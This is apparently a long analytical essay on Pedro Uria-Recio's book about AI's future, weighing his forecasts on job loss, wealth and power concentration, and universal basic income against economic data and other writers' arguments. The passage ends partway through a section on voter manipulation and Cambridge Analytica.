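# Pedro Uria-Recio's forecasts of AI and society: work, wealth, power and the rivalry between the United States and China

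## The author, the book and its general view

Pedro Uria-Recio is a Spanish business executive from Bilbao who has spent much of his career running data and artificial intelligence departments at large companies in Southeast Asia. In 2024 he published a long popular book about AI, first as *Machines of Tomorrow* and then, seven months later, as *How AI Will Shape Our Future*. The first part is a history, from ancient myths about artificial beings to present-day language models. The rest is mostly forecast. Uria-Recio expects AI to take over much of the work people are now paid to do, to concentrate wealth and political power, and to divide the world between an American and a Chinese sphere. In the very long run, he expects AI to merge with the human body.

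### Career

According to the author biography on the Goodreads page for *Cómo la IA Transformará Nuestro Futuro* (2024), the Spanish edition of his book, Uria-Recio studied telecommunications engineering in Bilbao and took an MBA at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He worked on telecoms and financial services at the consultancy McKinsey. He then led analytics at Axiata, a telecoms group with businesses across Asia, and became Chief Analytics and AI Officer at True Corporation, a telecoms company in Thailand. His unit at True used telecoms data to build products for advertising, credit scoring and consumer intelligence, according to *Pedro Uria-Recio*, a page on the site of the speakers' bureau GSpeakers.

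He moved from True to CIMB, one of Southeast Asia's largest banks, as Chief Data and AI Officer. He still held that post in spring 2026, as Money20/20's programme entry *Pedro Uria-Recio* lists him under that title for a roundtable on AI governance in financial services on 21 April.

### Editions and reception

*Machines of Tomorrow* came out on 18 February 2024 with the subtitle "From AI Origins to Superintelligence & Posthumanity". *Author Interview*, from the newsletter TheAIML at about that time, introduced Uria-Recio as one of two authors. The other was Randy McGraw, an American executive who had worked for DIRECTV, Singtel and Amazon Japan. The book was reissued under its new title on 29 September 2024, and booksellers' listings for the new edition name only Uria-Recio.

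Uria-Recio published the book himself. Booksellers list him as the publisher of both *How AI Will Shape Our Future* (2024) and the Spanish edition, *Cómo la IA Transformará Nuestro Futuro* (2024). The claim that the book is a bestseller therefore comes from its author, and it varies by market. The French edition, *Comment l'IA Transformera Notre Avenir*, is marketed as a bestseller in the United States and Germany. One retailer lists the English edition as number one in France and Germany and "now set to inspire US and UK readers". In his speaker profile of July 2025, SpeakerHub's *Data & AI Speaker* (2025), he says that the book topped Amazon charts in the United States, France, Germany and Spain. None of these claims comes with a sales figure, and Amazon ranks books within many narrow subject categories. The number of translations is also unclear, with six languages given in the speaker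 profile and five in the biography on Audible's *Pedro Uria-Recio*.

Uria-Recio's Goodreads page has 68 ratings, 57 of them four or five stars, and 20 written reviews. At least eleven of the reviews come from accounts that have reviewed nothing else, and all eleven were posted within days of the February launch or the September reissue. This pattern would fit with Uria-Recio asking friends and colleagues for reviews, as authors often do at a launch, but it does not prove that he did.

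The reviewers with a longer record are more useful. One, with 471 reviews, preferred the book to work by a better-known writer on AI. Another disliked the constant cross-references between chapters and thought they seemed like padding. A third found parts so repetitive that they read like generative AI output, but conceded that this might just be the author's style. On the recommendation site BookDNA, one author picked *Machines of Tomorrow* as the single book to read on AI because of its breadth. Web searches for the title in English, Spanish and German bring up no newspaper or journal reviews. That is some evidence that independent criticism is scarce, though a thorough search of news archives might find some.

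### The record of the argument

The forecasts below come from Uria-Recio's interviews and the summaries on his podcast, so the wording is seldom the book's own. The podcast is the closest to the text. In October 2024 he began releasing short episodes on individual chapters, including Uria-Recio's *Chapter 20* (2024), on cyborgs, and Uria-Recio's *Chapter 1* (2025), on ancient myths. The episodes' written descriptions are good evidence of his conclusions, but they summarize each chapter's conclusion in a sentence or two, in the third person, with little of the reasoning behind it.

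He speaks at more length in the interview with TheAIML, but several sentences in the printed text mean the opposite of what the context requires. After naming the end of human work as a danger, he appears to add that economic survival "may become more accessible", where he must have meant less. He appears to call for a foolproof way to make a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intelligence) share human values, but his next remarks explain why nobody can guarantee this. He also seems to say that Elon Musk received a brain implant, when the recipient was a patient of Musk's company Neuralink. Someone probably reworded the transcript carelessly. The text broadly agrees with the podcast, but its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

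Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a commercial summary, is the longest free account of the book and the least reliable of the three. It paraphrases the book loosely and adds passages by Shortform's own writers under the labels "Context", "Other Perspectives" and "Practical Tips". None of these passages are Uria-Recio's views. For example, Shortform's writers added the tip that readers might mow a neighbour's lawn in exchange for home repairs to get a feel for an economy with a guaranteed income.

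### Utopia and dystopia at the same time

TheAIML's interviewer asked Uria-Recio whether our grandchildren would inherit a utopia or a dystopia. He expects people to live in both at once, some closer to the utopia and others closer to the dystopia: "Both will coexist, with some faring better than others."

On the utopian side he listed a large increase in wealth, with programmes to redistribute it, and a stronger emphasis on environmental sustainability. He said in the interview that he would give three items but gave only two. The third is probably equity, since the matching podcast episode is titled "AI Utopia: Redistribution, Sustainability, Equity". On the dystopian side he listed the end of human work, a drift towards authoritarian government, the sorting of people into castes by how closely they are integrated with AI, and the erosion of any shared sense of what is true.

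Uria-Recio counts the new wealth as part of the utopia even though he says it will benefit "only a select few". The same event is good for the people who own the machines and bad for the people the machines replace, so for him, whether AI turns out well depends on which group is being considered. This connects his forecasts about jobs, power and geopolitics, which all concern who gains and who loses.

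The weak form of this view, that AI will make some people rich and others poor, is true of almost any technology, including the power loom. The stronger form is that AI will widen the gap between the two groups and make it hard to cross, until the group a person belongs to determines nearly everything about their life. This stronger claim could be wrong in at least two ways. Cheap AI tools might spread the gains widely and help people with little money or schooling the most, or AI might harm everyone alike. Uria-Recio himself says that nobody can predict the values of a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself, and a hostile one would leave no comfortable minority. His picture of two coexisting worlds fits best in what he calls the mid-term future, before any such system exists.

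Some accounts of the book present utopia and disaster as alternatives, which is a more familiar picture. Shortform says Uria-Recio believes AI could lead to either, depending on how societies manage the change. The episode notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *E113*, likewise connect the dystopian outcomes to a failure to regulate. The summary of the epilogue on Uria-Recio's podcast gives these accounts some support, because it describes a framework for managing the transition, which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome. The two pictures are compatible if policy can change how many people live on each side of the divide but never empties either side, in which case his proposals are attempts to move people to the better side.

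### Interlace

Uria-Recio's social forecasts are linked to a longer-term forecast that humans will gradually merge with AI through implants, brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect the brain directly to a machine) and genetic engineering. He calls this merging "Interlace". He told TheAIML that AI would help to design DNA and replacement organs, at first to treat diseases such as cancer and later to add abilities such as night vision. He thinks this will produce one or more new species over centuries, and he deliberately avoids calling that good or bad. The social forecasts need only his claim that the rich will get enhancements first, because they will be expensive at first, and that an economic gap may then become a biological one. An income gap can close within a generation if wages or taxes change, but a biological gap might not, and this is his strongest reason for thinking that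 the two worlds could drift permanently apart. However, many medical technologies began as luxuries and became ordinary, so the argument works only if the rich keep moving ahead faster than the older enhancements get cheap.

### Forecasts without dates

Uria-Recio refuses to say when his forecasts will come true. He told TheAIML that the mid-term future might be ten, twenty, thirty or even a hundred years away, "because the truth is, no one knows". His reason is that people who predicted dates for self-driving cars or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) had been wrong. He has not always kept to this rule. One of the talks he offers through SpeakerHub is called "The Next 20 Years with AI: What's Ahead?"

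His refusal to give dates is honest, but it also means that no one can fault his forecasts for being late. Readers can still test the direction of change, the mechanism behind it, and sometimes the order of events, as when he says that the rich will get enhancements before anyone else.

Uria-Recio said that AI goes through bouts of enthusiasm followed by "winters", when funding and interest collapse. He counted three so far, "and likely more to come". By his account, researchers in the 1960s promised general intelligence within a few decades and could not deliver it. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States government withdrew its money, and the work stopped until the 1980s. When the interviewer asked for the most embarrassing incident of AI's "teenage years", he said it might be this first winter, which he blamed on the researchers' excessive optimism and, in part, their arrogance.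 In early 2024 he thought the field was still far from general intelligence.

No winter has come in the nearly three years since. Investment has grown, and the models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, so recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious, unlike those of the 1960s. A financial crash could still come. In the AI Now Institute's podcast episode *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust*, the host and three guests consider whether the investment boom rests on real economic fundamentals or is a bubble, and how a crash might change AI policy. Such a crash would differ from the winter that Uria-Recio described, because investors could lose a great deal of money while the existing models kept working and companies kept using them.

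AI winters would have given workers, schools and governments time to adjust to the other changes Uria-Recio forecasts. If none come, those changes will arrive with less warning than he allowed for in 2024.

### The executive in the book

Uria-Recio's career shows in his choice of subjects. Much of the book's evidence comes from Asia. One chapter, listed on his podcast as "The Japanese Dilemma: Immigration or Humanoids", is about an ageing country's choice between foreign workers and robots, and another is about China's rise as an AI power. The book is structured like consultancy work, with scenarios first and then a framework for dealing with them. He also looks at AI from inside the large company. He told TheAIML that linear regression, a statistical method far older than computers, was still the most widely used algorithm in the corporate world and would probably stay so for the foreseeable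 future. Few researchers at an AI laboratory would have described the field that way in 2024, but a head of analytics sees how slowly companies take up new methods.

He also has a professional stake in the subject. His job is to get a bank to use AI, he has been an angel investor, and he offers talks through SpeakerHub on choosing profitable uses for AI and making money from data. He therefore has reasons to see the technology as powerful and its spread as inevitable. His experience also gives him knowledge that an outside critic would lack. He has sold consumer intelligence drawn from telecoms data, and he warns that AI can manipulate voters, citing Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political targeting. In a 2022 TEDx talk, he argued that regulation and encryption can protect privacy, but that freedom of choice is harder to preserve.

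Uria-Recio's position on work has moved away from what his commercial interest in AI would suggest. In his 2019 TEDx talk, *Artificial Intelligence will Make the Workplace More Human, Not Less*, given while he was head of analytics at Axiata, he argued that AI would take over repetitive, physical and even quantitative tasks and leave people free for creativity, emotional intelligence and complex problems. An employer about to automate would welcome that message. By early 2024, he still made his living from corporate AI, but he put the end of human work first among the dangers of AI.

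## Job loss, new work and economic growth

Uria-Recio puts the end of human work first on his list of dangers. Shortform's summary of the book gives the clearest account of how this would happen. Machines first take repetitive and monotonous jobs, such as those in long-haul trucking and manufacturing. Automation also spreads through logistics and the arts, though it is unclear from the summary whether Uria-Recio expects that to happen later. Eventually, AI and robotics might make most human work obsolete.

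Uria-Recio expects new jobs to appear in AI, computer science, robotics, software development and AI ethics, and many workers to successfully change roles. He expects people who stop learning and lack advanced technical skills to earn less, and he thinks this could destabilize societies. He proposes training people in judgement, creativity and complex problem-solving, where he believes humans do better than AI.

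These claims are hard to reconcile. If most human work becomes obsolete, retrained workers will lose their new jobs too, so retraining can help only during a transition. Uria-Recio gives no dates, so a 45-year-old worker cannot tell whether the transition will outlast their career. He also advises people to rely on their creativity, even though he expects AI to automate the arts. He may mean that AI will automate routine commercial art but not original work, but Shortform does not draw that distinction.

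### The comparison with horses

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995. Economists were still divided over his forecast thirty years later, according to *Labor in the Age of Automation*, a review written for the anniversary. Other writers named a specific year, as in Mother Jones' *Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025* (2017).

Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, offers the strongest argument that this time the forecast will come true. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *From Peak Horse to Peak Human* (2025), he compares human workers with horses. Horses kept their jobs through the first century of industrialization, and the railways created work for them, hauling goods to and from stations. The number of horses in the United States peaked at more than 20 million around 1915. Tractors and lorries then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3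 million were left. When machines took over physical work, horses had nothing else to offer, but people could move to jobs that required thought. AI automates thought, so if it learns each new job as quickly as the old ones, people will have no other kind of work to move to.

The usual reply is that Chace's argument assumes a fixed amount of work, which economists call the "lump of labour" fallacy, and that growing human wants keep creating new jobs. Mother Jones quoted a version that asked why laundry workers in the 1940s could find new jobs but truck drivers in the 2020s could not. Deloitte's *AI and the end of work* adds that machines make excellent coffee, but customers still pay for cafés with staff because they like dealing with a person. Deloitte accepts that AI is already disrupting some entry-level jobs, including in software engineering.

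Machines could also meet growing demand, so the effect on jobs depends mainly on whether new tasks keep appearing that people do better or more cheaply than AI. Economists often point out that, under the principle of comparative advantage, people can find work even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce and its owners prefer to use it for more valuable tasks. But this does not guarantee a decent wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for two dollars, an employer has no reason to pay that person more, unless customers specifically want a human. Similarly, horses could still pull carts in 1950, but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

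Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe a future on each side of this crux. In one, new kinds of expertise emerge that nobody can yet imagine, and the difficulty is moving workers from old jobs to new ones. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value, and the labour market no longer spreads income widely. Uria-Recio's advice on retraining suits the first future, and his warning about the end of work describes the second.

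### Which jobs went first

So far AI has put more pressure on graphic designers than on truck drivers. Economists at Goldman Sachs see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A Goldman memo in late October added finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

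Driverless trucks exist, but they have replaced very few drivers. In spring 2025, Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora later planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026, while the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers.

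Manufacturing does not fit the forecast either. American factories added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by investment in AI, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That is only one month, but Uria-Recio's order would suggest job losses.

His order fits earlier automation better than it fits generative AI. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators have made up a shrinking share of American workers since the 1980s, long before chatbots. With generative AI, repetitiveness seems to matter less than whether people do the job on a screen and how much harm a mistake can do. A company can give a chatbot to its whole marketing department in a day, whereas a driverless truck needs special hardware and can kill someone. Uria-Recio was right to include the arts, and customer service is repetitive enough to fit his rule.

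Job losses linked to AI are still small. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in the United States, which has roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, the economists estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

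The count relies on the reasons companies give, so it may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. Those reasons change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, but only 1,265 in October. The firm's Andy Challenger has suggested that companies may be cutting jobs to pay for AI even where AI is not doing the work.

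### Young workers

The best evidence that AI affects jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age at each level of exposure. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6 to 9% among older workers.

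The economists compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm at the same time, because companies that employ many young programmers might have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as rising interest rates. Among young workers in the most exposed jobs, employment still fell by 16% in relative terms, while pay hardly changed. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and grew where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

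Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extended the records to June 2026. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The 2025 figure of 16% was calculated differently, and on a consistent measure the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. 冷眸 (2026) explains this in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people and little from layoffs, so a count of layoffs would miss most of it.

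The economists present the gap as an early indicator and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of it also predates generative AI. They found no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy.

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, looked at the whole workforce. As they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, reasoning that mass automation would shift workers out of the most vulnerable jobs. In Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they reported that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was common at work. They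 found no relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. By June 2026 they were still finding no major unemployment from AI and an effect similar to that of the early internet, according to Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026).

The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible. If software companies keep their experienced programmers and stop hiring graduates, the share of Americans who work as programmers barely changes for several years, even though new graduates are already struggling to find work.

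In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026), Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper from the same month, compared graduates in different degree subjects. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying industries. Both results can be true because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

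Uria-Recio expected people without advanced skills to lose income, but the Census result points to losses among graduates, who have spent years acquiring such skills. The payroll study gives his forecast some support, because experience protected workers less in occupations that employ few graduates. In those occupations, employment trends among workers up to age 40 diverged according to their exposure to AI.

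### A low unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards and rules out mass unemployment so far. Rainey reported that the rate fell from 4.1% the month before because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force shrank by a million over the year. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out those who have given up. People also leave the labour force for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement, and one economist whom Rainey quoted read the same report as a sign of full employment.

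The rate also doesn't measure how long it takes to recover from losing a job. Goldman's economists found that displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

Job losses from AI may come later, in a recession. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) describes an analysis by Goldman's Joseph Briggs of how companies automated in past decades. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterward. Companies seem to put off replacing people until falling sales force them to cut costs. If they do the same with AI, low unemployment during an investment boom is weak evidence about what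 will happen in the next recession.

Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers eventually, assuming it raises productivity by 15%. In August 2025 he had estimated 6 to 7%. Even 9% is far below the "most human work" in Uria-Recio's forecast. For that forecast to hold, AI would have to take over new tasks as fast as they appear, as in Chace's comparison.

### Does retraining work?

Some of the jobs that Uria-Recio recommends are already among the most exposed. He listed software development as a source of new work, but young software developers are one of the groups whose employment fell in the payroll study. Wilkins reports that unemployment among young technology workers has also risen above the industry average.

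Most of the new work that economists can so far trace to AI is in construction. Goldman's economists estimate that the kinds of construction used to build data centres have added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the normal trend. These jobs need electricians and steelworkers, whom Uria-Recio's list leaves out, and end when the building is finished.

His more general advice, to develop judgement, creativity and problem-solving, has better support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may mostly replace codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books. That would explain why experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared better than young ones. If they are right, judgement learned on the job still gives people an advantage.

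A model can reduce hiring even without that judgement, because one experienced person can correct the drafts of a model that does the work of several juniors. Problem-solving looks less secure than judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a widely used software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. They also cite Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), who found that AI could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks. The models have improved a great deal since then.

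The Huxiu commentary argues that beginners acquire judgement by doing simple, low-risk tasks such as searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets. AI now does these tasks, and each company saves money by using it. A course can teach someone how experts make decisions, but it is a poor substitute for several years of making small decisions. If the argument is right, retraining programmes would need to include paid junior work that companies no longer have a reason to offer.

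### Thirteen to sixteen trillion dollars

Uria-Recio cites optimistic forecasts by McKinsey, his former employer, and the accounting and consulting firm PwC that AI could be worth US$13–16 trillion by 2030. The lower number comes from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), which simulated how companies worldwide would adopt five kinds of AI, such as computer vision and virtual assistants, and subtracted transition costs. It concluded that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or about 1.2% of extra growth a year.

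The higher number, $15.7 trillion, comes from PwC's *Sizing the Prize* (2017), which estimated that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The report attributed $6.6 trillion to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more because products would be better and more personalized. Shortform's summary gives the same two causes for the rise in wealth that Uria-Recio expects.

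Both reports forecast potential gains and came out years before ChatGPT. Neither shows that ordinary workers would receive the money. In McKinsey's model, replacing labour with machines contributes up to about $9 trillion before costs, which means much of the wealth in Uria-Recio's utopia would come from the same job displacement he fears.

So far, the clearest economic effect of AI in the United States is the spending on building it. Annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of US output, according to Lichtenberg's report on the layoff count. McKinsey and PwC, by contrast, were mainly forecasting the gains from using AI, which PwC put at 14.5% of output for North America by 2030.

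Evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive is still scarce, as Wilkins notes. The workplace analytics company ActivTrak even found that people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more a day working than those who do not, though people with more to do may use AI more. Small productivity gains would fit the modest job losses, because companies that replaced many workers would produce as much with fewer paid hours, and productivity would jump. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI so far, so the gains may come late, as they did with electricity and computers. If they arrive by 2030, nobody will be able to measure them exactly, because there is no world without AI to compare with, but an extra 1.2% of growth every year would be hard to miss.

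## Concentration of wealth and political power

Uria-Recio expects that if AI produces the wealth McKinsey and PwC forecast, a small group will own it and gain political power from it. His book's cover draws on the poster for *Metropolis*, a 1927 film about a city whose rulers live in towers above the workers who run its machines. He describes the film's robot as a warning about "unchecked technological power in the hands of a few".

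Uria-Recio argues that AI will create great wealth owned by few people, while everyone else loses paid work and comes to depend on redistribution. In his view, whoever controls the technology and the payments will then have power over the people who rely on them.

Uria-Recio supports some of these claims much better than others. He cites published forecasts for the new wealth, and his claim about dependence on redistribution follows from job displacement, because people without wages or savings need another source of money. But he states without argument that the wealth will go to a few people. Shortform reports his view that AI will let "select people" dominate vast groups, but does not explain who these people are or why competition would not spread the gains. He also asserts that governments will use UBI to control their citizens, but neither his interviews nor the summaries explain how.

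The argument also involves two groups of rulers with conflicting interests. Companies and their shareholders own the AI, but a government pays the UBI. A government that can tax AI companies heavily enough to support a whole population has considerable power over them. If the companies can refuse to pay, there is no UBI to control people with. The public would be under a single power only if the companies and the government worked together.

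### Using AI and owning it

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. DNA sequencing, a famous case of falling prices, got cheaper at a quarter of that pace. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

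People can also run good models without paying an AI company. In 2025 the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work. This counts against the part of Uria-Recio's forecast in which people with less access to AI rank lower. The best models are a partial exception, because *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running them has become more expensive each year. Rich people and companies may therefore always use better models than everyone else, even as last year's best model becomes almost free.

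Cheap access to a technology doesn't necessarily spread its ownership. Cheap electricity let households run washing machines without giving them shares in the power company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

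The companies that make the best-known models mostly rent their computers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. So no single company controls AI, and the owners of the chips and the makers of the models have to share the profits.

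Competition could still pass most of the gains on to users. A company cannot charge much for a model for long if a rival can match it within a year. This is the best argument against Uria-Recio's "select few", but the cost of competing weakens it. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A large, one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few newcomers can raise that much, and competition is more likely to disappear from a market with five or six companies than from one with fifty.

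The companies that own the chips belong to shareholders, so the figures on computing power do not directly show which people get rich. Pension funds own shares in all five of the big chip owners. But in the United States, according to Federal Reserve data, the richest 10% of households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own. If AI moves income from wages to profits, most of that income will go to people who are already wealthy unless governments tax it or spread the ownership. Uria-Recio does not make this argument, but it makes his claim that few people will own the wealth plausible.

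### Basic income as a gift and as a leash

Uria-Recio (2024) presents universal basic income (UBI) as part of a good future in chapter 22, but as a means for governments to control their citizens in chapter 23. The epilogue recommends social safety nets. He also asks who would fund a UBI, how to structure it and how to stop it from discouraging work, but Shortform doesn't report any answers.

These positions are consistent if the design of the payment determines which future follows. The conditions attached to it probably matter most. A UBI by definition goes to everyone, so a payment made only to citizens who stayed away from protests would not be a UBI. But a government could turn a UBI into such a payment. Governments already require people on unemployment benefit to look for work, and once most of the population lives on a public payment, a government would only have to change the law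 to add a new condition.

The political power that UBI gives a government also depends on whether it can cut payments to individuals or only to everyone at once. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. The veto cut everyone's dividend equally, which angered voters and gave him no hold over any particular critic. To control individuals, a government has to be able to stop one person's payments while continuing everyone else's, and independent courts make that difficult. UBI is therefore most dangerous in a country that is already authoritarian, and it seems more likely to strengthen such a government than to create one.

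A citizen who cannot earn a wage has only one state to turn to for income. Most people already depend on an employer who can cut off their pay, but they can look for another employer, and a UBI would make it easier to leave a bad one.

The security of a UBI depends partly on how it is funded. A UBI funded by annual taxes on a few AI companies depends on the goodwill of each new parliament and on those companies' willingness to remain in the country and pay. If citizens instead owned shares in the companies through a public fund, they would have an owner's claim on the profits. White (2025) notes in *From innovation to inequality* that some of UBI's strongest advocates run AI companies, and LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that their proposals would not change who controls technology, production and data. Shared ownership would answer part of that objection, although a fund with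 millions of small owners could still leave the decisions to its managers.

### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a non-profit backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month as a comparison group. White says 3,000 people received $1,000 a month, but that is the size of both groups together.

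The payments reduced work modestly. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour market, and they worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Most of the extra time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of the recipients' jobs.

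This partly answers Uria-Recio's question about whether a UBI would discourage work, at least while jobs are available. It cannot test his fear that a government could control people who depend on it for all their income, perhaps for the rest of their lives. The payer was a research organization with no police force and no interest in how the recipients voted. It told them in advance when the payments would end, and most of them could earn a living without the money. Reproducing total dependence on a government in a trial would put the participants in the danger he describes.

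### Governments that do not need their people

A government that can cut off its critics still needs a motive to do so. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, described one in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. Duvenaud thinks that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. He argues that once AI can produce goods and fight more cheaply than people can, citizens become an expense to the state.

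People without jobs could improve their lives only by pressing the government for a larger share of what the machines produce, and they would have plenty of time to do it. Governments can tolerate road blockades and mass protests today partly because most people have to go to work. If 30 or 40% of the population were free to protest every day, Duvenaud thinks, a state that allowed it would collapse, so governments would restrict the right to protest. They would also lose a practical reason to let people move about freely, since the economy would no longer depend on it.

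In the same interview, he argues that UBI might set citizens against each other. When people create their own wealth, one person can succeed without taking anything from others. But if everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, each group gains by persuading the government that another group's way of life deserves less. He concedes that citizens could also campaign together for a bigger pot.

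Duvenaud's argument applies even without a tyrant, because any party in power, even one that had promised to protect people's jobs and rights, would face the same pressure from rival states. In *Metropolis*, the workers can bring the city to a halt by leaving their machines. Citizens in Duvenaud's scenario would lack this power, and Uria-Recio's account leaves out that mechanism.

Wiblin objected that if people own the AIs, the profits will make people richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted he had no decisive argument and that humans might go on collecting a small share forever.

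A stronger reply is that rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and no fighting, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Supporting people would also take a smaller share of output as the machine economy grew, so the owners would need only a little goodwill or fear of unrest to keep paying. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, although many other governments that live on oil revenue have neglected their people.

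Duvenaud could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that working people pay for pensions. No democracy has yet had to survive with most of its voters economically unnecessary. The disagreement is about whether voting rights and courts can outlast the conditions that produced them, and how much a country loses to its rivals by spending on its citizens. A state could afford a decent universal basic income if it cost 3% of output, even in a fierce competition. But the cost would keep rising if the competition were over land and energy that people and machines both need, as Duvenaud expects in the long run. American unemployment is 4.0%, so either outcome is a long way off.

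### Manipulation

Uria-Recio also expects AI to weaken democracy by manipulating voters. He told TheAIML that Cambridge Analytica had demonstrated the threat, and that such manipulation would make political systems more authoritarian.

Cambridge Analytica is a weak example of technology being used to sway voters. The firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and told clients that it could predict people's personalities and target political advertising at them. Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the firm and told Parliament in October 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. She said its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and that some staff had worried that its marketing exaggerated what it could do. She found no involvement in the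 Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Her investigation covered the firm's misuse of data and did not measure whether its advertising changed any votes.

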